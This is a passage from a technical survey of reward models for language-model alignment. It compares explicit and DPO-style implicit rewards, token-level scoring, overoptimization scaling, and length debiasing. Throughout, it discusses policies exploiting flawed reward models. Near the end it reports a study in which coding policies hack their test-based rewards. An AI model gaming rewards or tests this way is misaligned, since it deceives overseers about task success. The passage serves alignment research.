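Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem for a simplified setting. The backbone stays fixed, every training response is one token long, both models are able to rank all training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. Gradient descent then drives the training loss of both models to zero, but they behave very differently on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training. The implicit model's accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the hidden vectors look like. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least every pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. (This separator is the shortest weight vector that puts each chosen training response at least 1 point above its rejected partner.)

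In the proof for the implicit model, responses are one token long, so the softmax normalizer cancels from the score difference, which then depends only on the rows for the chosen and rejected tokens. Training therefore never changes the rows for other tokens, and the score difference between two unseen tokens stays at zero. Accuracy on these pairs is 50%, because a tie counts as half correct.

The guarantee for the explicit model depends on the quality of the hidden vectors. The one-token assumption also puts the implicit model at a disadvantage, because an explicit model reads the token before scoring it, whereas an implicit model only looks up the token's row. In a longer response, however, the implicit model reads every token except the last, as context for the ones that follow. If the backbone is trained as well, the update contains further terms that depend on the architecture, so Razin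 and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments.

### Paraphrases of a few stock replies

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing replies, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, then trained reward models to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones.

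This is far below the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. That fits the analysis of longer responses, but the handwritten replies may also have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing replies used in training, but none of the agreeing replies used in training do. An implicit model that has learned to make "My" less likely as an opening word would give lower scores to the replies it should prefer. It would still be relying on wording, and the explicit models didn't have this problem after training on the same replies. But other paraphrases might well have given a figure closer to 50%.

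### Chat and mathematics

For the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat responses, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and to translate them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had changed the meaning. They also tested on mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives average accuracy over the six models, with three training runs each.

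| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
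| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the differences don't come from one of them failing to fit the data.

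On chat, the explicit models did better on every version of the test, but they had this advantage before any rewording, and rewording didn't increase it. Paraphrasing lowered scores by practically the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. Razin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. They argue that even the ordinary test responses amount to a change of wording, because they resemble the training responses in kind but use different words. That is reasonable, but it means the chat results can't separate sensitivity to wording from other causes of poor generalization.

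The results on mathematics give stronger support. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit models ranked 98.8% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, while the implicit ones were close to chance. Razin and colleagues classify this shift from training to test data as a change of wording within the same subject. After training on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit models ranked 73.7% of the same pairs correctly, and the explicit ones were close to chance. So the training data can affect which formula does better on a test.

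The implicit models also did better on code after both kinds of training, for reasons that Razin and colleagues leave open. One possible reason is that RewardBench's code pairs contrast a correct program with a nearly identical buggy one. A score built from individual tokens may be an advantage when the two programs differ by a single token. The near-equal results on UltraFeedback after mathematics training mean little, since both kinds of model scored slightly below chance.

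### Which part of the formula matters

An implicit model uses the hidden vectors at every position and subtracts a reference model's log-probability, while the standard explicit model uses only the last hidden vector. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the average of all the response's hidden vectors, and implicit models without a reference model, but neither change removed the pattern.

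In a variant called an explicit generative reward model, the language model is given the prompt and response and asked whether the answer is correct. The reward is the probability of "Yes". This score is also a token probability that goes through the softmax, but the token is the same for every response, so training on a chosen response never pushes down another response just because its words differ. These models behaved much like the ones with a linear head. Their accuracy averaged 66.6% over the reworded chat tests, against 60.2% for the implicit models, and was 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens rather than from using token probabilities in general.

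Razin and colleagues also compared reward margins, defined as the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all scores on the test. Explicit models had the wider margin in every category, for instance 1.01 against 0.81 on UltraFeedback. Wider margins can speed up reinforcement learning, but the margin doesn't depend on which response scores higher. On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback had a margin of 1.09 but ranked barely half the pairs correctly, so a policy trained on such problems would get a strong reward signal that carries almost no information about which response is better.

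### Does judging require being able to write?

A different explanation starts from the generation-verification gap, the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a language model as having this gap if, for some $N$, the response it selects from $N$ of its own is better on average than a single sampled response. In creative writing, the gap grew with $N$ and was larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B at every $N$.

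An implicit reward model can raise a response's score only by making the response more likely relative to the reference model. So it might seem that an implicit model has to learn to generate good answers to identify them, while an explicit model only has to identify them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model scored by its token probabilities can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still rarely generate a correct one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and renormalizing gives a new model that scores every correct answer exactly $\delta$ above every wrong one. The total probability of a correct answer grows by at most that factor, which is about 22,000 when $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model generates one about once in 45 million.

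This argument has a limit. If every correct answer outscores every wrong one by at least $\delta$, the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=4$ in the same example, the model would almost always write a correct answer. A perfect verifier with a wide enough margin is therefore also a good generator. But a verifier can be accurate with only a tiny margin, and training compares only the pairs in the dataset.

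Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 ten-vertex graphs, each paired with a correct route and an incorrect ordering of the vertices.

On 200 new graphs, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model produced no correct routes when prompted to write one for each graph. Separate runs on graphs with 8 or 12 vertices gave similar results.

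The experiment shows that an implicit reward model can judge responses without being able to write correct ones. However, the task suits a token-by-token score, because every response lists each vertex once and the model only has to check whether an edge joins each vertex to the next. The difficulty of writing correct responses could still hold implicit models back on other tasks.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, supports the rival explanation. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that fitting the DPO objective requires a larger model. It also attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens. It finds that removing the log-softmax from the formula makes the implicit reward model more effective.

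That repair doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Razin and colleagues' account would also predict an improvement. Without the softmax, the coefficient $\rho_{kl}$ becomes 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others, so different words no longer lower each other's scores. The capacity argument can't explain Razin and colleagues' results, since their implicit models fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. But they trained on at most 2,000 pairs, and capacity could matter more with larger datasets.

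*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) uses the generation-verification gap to explain why RLHF tends to produce better policies than DPO. It proves that the two methods return the same policy if optimization is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy network can. It argues that, in practice, a simple rule for judging answers is easier to learn from preference pairs than a complicated policy that satisfies it, even when both use the same network, so reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules.

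Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences between policies, but not differences in how accurately reward models rank responses. A preference for simple rules could reduce overoptimization or worsen it, because "longer is better" is also a simple rule.

### Earlier and later measurements

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on that dataset and five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

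Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had LLaMA3-8B models write new responses. The explicit model did better in both cases.

An exception was the implicit Gemma-2B model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which was slightly better on two of the five other datasets. It also scored higher on RewardBench (60.1% against 56.3%), mostly because of a 12-point lead on reasoning. That lead resembles the later results on mathematics and code, but the implicit model did worse on reasoning after training on either of the other two training sets.

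The two papers disagree about familiar data. On UltraFeedback, the explicit models led by at most 2.7 points in Lin and colleagues' experiments and by 10.6 in Razin and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 training pairs and Razin and colleagues used 2,000, which may partly explain the difference. More pairs cover more wordings, which should help a model that depends on wording. But Lin and colleagues also tuned the two kinds of model separately and trained the implicit models for twice as many passes over the data.

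Results from a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), are consistent with most of these results. Each of its prompts calls for one of four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the right response 39.3% of the time and the implicit one from the same family 31.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both models have the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, but their training data weren't matched, so the scoring formula may not account for the whole difference.

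### From ranking errors to exploits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how often a reward model ranks a given pair correctly. Lin and colleagues also ran one experiment in which the reward model guided further training. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a Gemma-2B policy, took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair, trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

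The explicit model was evidently the better guide. But picking the best of eight applies only mild optimization pressure, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 1.2, and both policies were still improving slightly in the second round, so the experiment doesn't show which reward model would perform better once overoptimization begins.

A reward model is exploitable if it scores bad answers too highly. Ranking paraphrases poorly doesn't necessarily make it so, because underrating good answers in unfamiliar words does little harm. But the one-step analysis suggests how bad answers could come to be overrated, since training can raise the scores of paraphrases of rejected responses. In the experiment with stock replies, the implicit models scored paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement. However, the accuracy figures don't compare paraphrased disagreement with the original agreeing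 replies. If the original replies still score highest, a policy that maximizes the reward will use them.

One could check this by generating many rewordings of good and bad answers and seeing which kind gets the highest score overall. One could also have a different model paraphrase the winners of best-of-n sampling, then score them again. A large drop in the proxy reward with little change in the gold reward would show that the policy had been rewarded for its wording.

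Implicit rewards may also be vulnerable to differences in response length. *LaSeR* (2025) notes that an implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its size depends on the length of the response, and that incorrect solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones. If each token adds 0.005 on average, a 400-token answer scores 2 and an 800-token answer scores 4. An explicit reward model can also learn to favour length, but its formula doesn't add a term for every token. Scoring unfinished responses is a separate problem because, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out, training constrains only the total for the whole response.

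The decisive test is to compare gold reward at equal KL divergence. For the implicit model, part of the answer comes almost for free. Maximizing its reward with the same $\beta$ and reference model that define it gives back the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself, so every DPO-trained policy is already one point on the curve. A smaller KL penalty $\beta'$ gives a policy proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'},$$

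which exaggerates whatever DPO changed, including any mistaken preferences about wording. Policies trained with DPO can overoptimize even without this extra push, but a comparison with the explicit formula would need the whole curve for both.

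## Token-level rewards under optimization

An implicit reward model's score is a sum with one term per token. Some developers also train explicit reward models to score every token, mostly so that the policy learns which parts of a response were good or bad. A sum may be more restrictive than a single judgement of the whole response, and so leave less to exploit, but this depends on how much of the text each term can take into account.

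### What a sum over tokens can express

Suppose a reward model rates two-word film reviews by adding up a score $s$ for each word that doesn't depend on context, and more favourable reviews should get higher rewards. "Very good" should get a higher reward than "very bad", which requires $s(\text{good})>s(\text{bad})$, since "very" adds the same amount to both. But "not bad" should get a higher reward than "not good", which requires the opposite, so no set of word scores ranks both pairs correctly.

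Summing fixed per-word scores restricts the reward class, but in an unhelpful way. If any word has a positive score, the policy maximizes its reward by repeating the highest-scoring word up to the length limit.

In current token-factorized rewards, each term can depend on the token and all the text before it, so "good" can score 1 after "very" and −1 after "not". The sum of these terms can reproduce any whole-response score, because the last term depends on the entire response and can equal that score while every other term is zero.

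The terms of an implicit reward are less free, because they come from probabilities that must add up to 1 at every step. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that this costs nothing in principle. They treat each token $a_t$ as a separate decision, made in a state $s_t$ that consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. For any token-level reward $r$, the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under a KL penalty satisfies

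$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected future reward, minus the KL penalty, under the optimal policy from state $s$. It is zero once the response is finished. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the $V$ terms cancel except for $-V(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. The summed log-ratios therefore rank responses to the same prompt exactly as $r$ does and lead to the same optimal policy.

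For example, suppose the reference model gives each of the four reviews a probability of 1/4, $\beta=1$, and only "very good" earns a reward, 2 points at its last word. The optimal policy raises the probability of "very" from 0.5 to 0.81, so "very" gets a log-ratio of 0.48, and "good" after it gets 0.57. These add up to 1.05, which is the reward of 2 minus a constant of 0.95. Each of the other three reviews earns no reward, so its log-ratios add up to −0.95. The word "very" has a positive score even though it earns nothing under $r$, because a review must start with "very" to earn the reward.

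Token-level scoring can affect optimization in two separate ways. Training a reward model to score tokens may lead it to a different solution, with different response totals and therefore different errors to exploit. Dividing a given total differently among the tokens can change the path that training takes, but not which policy maximizes expected total reward, because each response's total stays the same.

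### Searching harder against the learned score

*From r to Q* also shows how to optimize an implicit reward without further training. Rearranging the formula for a whole response gives

$$\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-V(s_0),$$

so the likeliest response is the one with the best combination of high reward and plausibility under the reference model. The paper looked for it with beam search, which keeps several of the likeliest partial responses at each step. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 new posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

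Keeping five partial responses instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as overoptimization. Part of the effect may come from the search procedure, since some beam-search programs rank candidates by their average log-probability per token, which can favour long and repetitive text. The experiment shows that a token-level reward can fail under harder search. It did not test a whole-response reward, so it does not show that a token-level reward fails sooner.

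### Overoptimization in direct alignment

DPO is one of several direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods overoptimize too. They compared three losses, each a function of the gap $z$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

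| Method | Loss | Effect once $z$ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Stops widening the gap |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Pulls the gap back towards 1 |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model and loss. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further, because the same gap then requires a larger change in the probabilities.

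These methods have no separate proxy reward to track, so the researchers plotted quality against KL divergence. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 new posts. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO and SLiC on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

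In runs with a small $\beta$, the 6.9-billion-parameter model typically did best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data, then got worse while KL kept growing. Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain this early decline, because the model had not yet seen any pair twice.

The smallest model reached much higher KL at the same settings, and its performance began to decline almost at once. IPO generally kept KL lower than the other two losses did, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops rewarding wider gaps. Perhaps IPO did better because it corrects gaps that have grown too wide, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

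Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't show that the formula's logarithm is needed.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward a linear fit on response length could explain. Length explained more in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that models with limited capacity or a tight KL budget rely more on simple features, which would fit the evidence that small reward models are easier to exploit. Correcting for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

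Among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the training loss had a visible relationship with the win rate.

All of these runs used a reward summed over tokens, and their curves look much like those Gao and colleagues found with whole-response reward models. The models, tasks and quality measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that summing over tokens gave much protection against overoptimization.

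### Equal losses, different policies

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody has judged $y_3$. If the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, and is lowest when those two probabilities are equal.

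| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.693 |

Policy B almost always gives the response that nobody has judged, yet it has the same loss as policy A. (The paper's version puts all the probability on $y_3$, which is the limit of policies like B.) The same problem occurs without disagreement between annotators. With a single label for $y_1$ over $y_2$, any two policies that make $y_1$ a thousand times likelier than $y_2$ have the same loss, however likely they make $y_3$.

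A separate reward model can also overrate $y_3$, because its loss doesn't involve the score of $y_3$ either. With $\beta=0.1$, overrating $y_3$ by 0.69 points is enough to make policy B optimal. The problem in this example comes from missing data, so it applies to whole-response scores as much as to sums over tokens. However, a developer can inspect or retrain a separate reward model before any policy learns from it, whereas in direct alignment the error is already in the policy.

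The example also shows only that a bad solution exists. If the policy stored one adjustable number per response and started from equal probabilities, training on both labels together would leave all three probabilities at one third. To test a network with shared weights, the researchers built a decision tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each with three options. They trained a recurrent network to imitate three of the 27 possible paths, then applied each of the three losses to a single preference between two of those paths, with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

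All three methods generally moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data, mostly to a few of them. The probability of both paths in the preference pair could fall considerably, including that of the preferred one. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noticeably different results, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. The experiment used a single preference, an extreme case of scarce data, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about language models. It does show that ordinary training can reach solutions that move probability outside the preference data.

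Rafailov and colleagues offer a second explanation that relies on the token-level view. The value of an unfinished response satisfies

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta},$$

where $s'$ is the state after token $a$. The sum includes tokens that never followed this text in the data. Suppose that one such token has a probability of 1% and that the model wrongly values it at 2, while every other option is worth 0. With $\beta=1$, the error adds 0.06 to the value of the text before it. With $\beta=0.1$, it adds 1.54. Earlier tokens then get credit for leading towards a mistake, which might explain why policies with a small $\beta$ deteriorate fastest.

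This is an interpretation of the trained network, though, since DPO never computes these values. The same formula describes the optimal policy for a whole-response reward, where all of $r$ arrives at the last token. In either case, overrating an ending makes the opening that leads to it look attractive.

### Changing or training the token scores

Any advantage of token-level rewards should come from assigning credit to the right tokens. *From r to Q* gives an encouraging example. The researchers took a summary of a post about a $38,000 entry-level job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. A DPO model's log-ratios singled out the altered words and hardly changed elsewhere. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a less encouraging example. On a mathematics problem, the log-ratios gave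 high scores to line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer and largely missed the decisive dollar amounts.

Such misplaced credit could matter under optimization. If line breaks are equally overrated in both answers of a pair, the excess reward cancels in the training loss, so training doesn't correct it. A policy that maximizes the score can still raise it by adding more line breaks. A few illustrations can't show how common either pattern is.

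Some direct alignment methods adjust how individual tokens contribute to the reward. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) modify SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. They count only tokens whose probability is below the response's average, reasoning that predictable tokens contribute little to a preference. They report better results on chat benchmarks and less overoptimization, which they attribute to using less of the KL budget on unimportant tokens. Since SimPO's reward is also token-level, this is evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but not that token-level rewards are safer than whole-response ones.

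*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the tokens but steers how DPO divides credit among them. It prompts a language model once to improve a response and once to make it worse, then compares the probabilities the model gives each original token under the two prompts. This gives each token a score between −0.5 and 0.5, which guides DPO training. The method beat plain DPO by up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. These benchmark results are for finished policies and don't show how quality would change under stronger optimization.

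A separately trained token-level reward model allows a cleaner comparison. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 make small improvements to the rejected responses in a preference dataset, then trained reward models to prefer the edited versions. Because most of each response stays the same, the edits show which tokens matter. One reward model scored whole responses, and another scored each token and averaged the scores. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had Claude compare the results with those of an older OpenAI model.

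| Training data | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited responses | Per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |
| Edited responses | Whole response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Original pairs | Whole response | 46.5% ± 1.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that both the edits and the token-level rewards help, but nearly all of the improvement came from the edits. Token-level rewards added 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. They did halve the time PPO needed to reach its best performance, from four hours to two.

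Their design may also create a new way to exploit the reward model. The reward model learns to rank responses by their average token score, but PPO receives a reward at every token and, unless it heavily discounts later rewards, maximizes the total. A 100-token answer averaging 0.02 per token ranks above a 400-token answer averaging 0.01, but the shorter answer's total is 2 and the longer one's is 4. A policy could therefore increase its reward by writing longer answers, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

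Chen and colleagues avoid log-ratios by training a separate network whose output for each token estimates a Q-function, the total future reward expected after choosing that token. They used a 70-billion-parameter network to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With PPO, the Llama model's accuracy on math problems averaged 5.85 points higher than with a reward model that scores finished answers, and 4.56 points higher than with an earlier token-level design. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, training converged 12 times faster than with the reward model that scores finished answers.

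These results are stronger evidence than win rates, because whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The whole-answer reward model could rank test pairs more accurately and still produce the weaker policy, so held-out accuracy again failed to identify the better training signal. But final accuracy doesn't show whether a policy ended up better because it learned faster or because it found fewer exploits.

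### Dividing a fixed score

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of how credit is divided. They keep one whole-response reward model and distribute its score over sentences, over tokens, or first over sentences and then over the tokens in each. They argue that dividing the score very finely can do harm, because people judge whole responses and a noisy overall score carries little information about single tokens. In their main experiments, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO against a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

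Late in training, the token-only version had moved furthest from the starting policy, with an average KL of 0.0090 over three runs, compared with 0.0062 for the sentence-only version and 0.0052 for the ordinary undivided reward. In an illustrative run at a higher learning rate, the rewards for two earlier token-level methods fell below zero and stayed there for much of training while KL kept growing. The two-stage method remained stable. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini rated the two-stage method's responses better than those from ordinary RLHF 53% of the time and worse 36.5% of the time.

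The policy did poorly even on the proxy reward, so the breakdown wasn't overoptimization. Greater stability could help a policy exploit a flawed reward model more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistributing the reward across tokens can't correct the reward model's errors. If the model overrates a bad response, the tokens of that response share the undeserved reward.

### Scores for unfinished responses

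An ordinary reward model can also give token-level guidance if it scores the unfinished response at every token. The policy's weights stay fixed, and each candidate for the next token gets a bonus based on the score of the text with that token added. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on full responses can give unfinished ones arbitrary scores, because the training loss doesn't include those scores. Such a model could score every unfinished response 0 and every finished one accurately, and it would then guide only the choice of the last token.

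Token-level guidance can also apply far more optimization pressure than choosing among finished responses. If a method samples ten candidate tokens at each step and keeps the highest-scoring one, each step can add up to 1.4 to the KL divergence, by the formula for best-of-10. Over 100 tokens that could reach 140, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000 complete responses. All of this optimization targets scores that the training data never constrained. Practical methods apply less pressure because they weigh the reward against each token's original probability.

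Rashid and colleagues propose also training the reward model on unfinished responses, by cutting both responses in a pair to the same length and keeping the original label. Many of these labels are wrong, because the better response may not have the better opening. With enough data and a flexible enough model, though, the difference between two scores reflects the probability that a full response with the first opening beats one with the second. That probability depends on how the responses in the dataset continue, so it could be misleading for a policy that continues them differently.

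They compared the two kinds of guidance using a different reward model, trained on full responses, as the judge. Higher scores are better within each column, and the margins are standard errors.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Trained on full responses | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
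| Trained on unfinished responses too | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best of 10 full responses | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

Guidance from the ordinary reward model beat no guidance, so its scores for unfinished text were not arbitrary, even though the loss allowed them to be. Training the reward model on unfinished responses clearly helped on summaries. The benefit was less clear on the other two tasks, where choosing the best of ten complete responses worked much better than either kind of guidance.

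### Dense rewards and the missing comparison

Many researchers expect dense rewards, which give feedback on parts of a task, to reduce reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. The sparse reward gave full credit if the code passed every test and none otherwise, while the dense reward gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Policies trained with the dense reward began to hack slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and hacking eventually reached about the same level under both rewards.

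The dense reward did not delay the policies' first hack, but hacking then took longer to become widespread. Partial credit raises the average reward, so a successful hack exceeds the average by less. If one response in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 by hacking and the others get 0, it is 0.94 above the group's average. If the others earn 0.5 for partly working code, it is only 0.47 above, and a training step that depends on this difference reinforces the hack less. The hack still earns the highest reward, so hacking eventually becomes widespread anyway.

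That experiment varied partial credit for a finished program, not scores for individual tokens. No published experiment appears to have compared matched token-level and whole-response reward models by gold reward at equal KL divergence. Ideally, such a test would also train a third policy that receives the token-level model's total only at the end of each response. Suppose the first two policies differed. If the third performed like the token-level policy, the difference would come from the reward model's errors. If it performed like the whole-response policy, the difference would come from how the reward reached the policy during training.

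## Narrowing what the reward model can see

A linear head computes the reward only from the hidden vector, so if that vector contained no information about a response's length, no choice of weights could reward length. Several designs therefore keep the scalar head but limit the features that reach it, either during training or by editing the finished model. They most often target length, which policies also exploit in direct alignment.

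### Removing a direction by hand

Suppose the hidden vector has two entries, one for correctness and one for length, and the head gives each a weight of 1. To remove a direction $p$, a vector of length 1, one subtracts the part of the hidden vector $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p.$$

If $p=(0,1)$, this sets the length entry to zero. In practice, researchers estimate $p$ from examples. If the longer examples are also more correct, the estimate might be $(0.6,\,0.8)$.

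| Response | Hidden vector | Original score | Without (0, 1) | Without (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Long and wrong | (1, 4) | 5 | 1 | −0.32 |
| Longer and better still | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | 0.28 |

Both edits stop the long wrong answer from beating the short correct one. But the second also ranks the best answer below the short correct one, because it removes some of the credit for correctness along with the credit for length.

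With a linear head, one can make the same change by editing the weights, since

$$w^\top\big(h-(p^\top h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(p^\top w)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

In the last column, the edited weights are $(0.16,\,-0.12)$. The reward model now gives correctness about a sixth of its former weight and penalizes length.

### Two heads, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separate length from quality while the reward model trains. They put two linear heads on the same hidden vector and use the sum of their scores, $r_Q+r_L$, in the Bradley-Terry loss. An added term pulls the heads apart:

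$$\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head is perfectly correlated with length and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. Another term, $|w_Q^\top w_L|$, pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. A quality head with zero weights would satisfy both terms, so the researchers normalize the weights. After training, they discard the length head and optimize the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

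The sum of two linear heads is itself a linear head, so the design doesn't shrink the class of reward functions. It uses penalties to sort the features into two groups, then discards one group.

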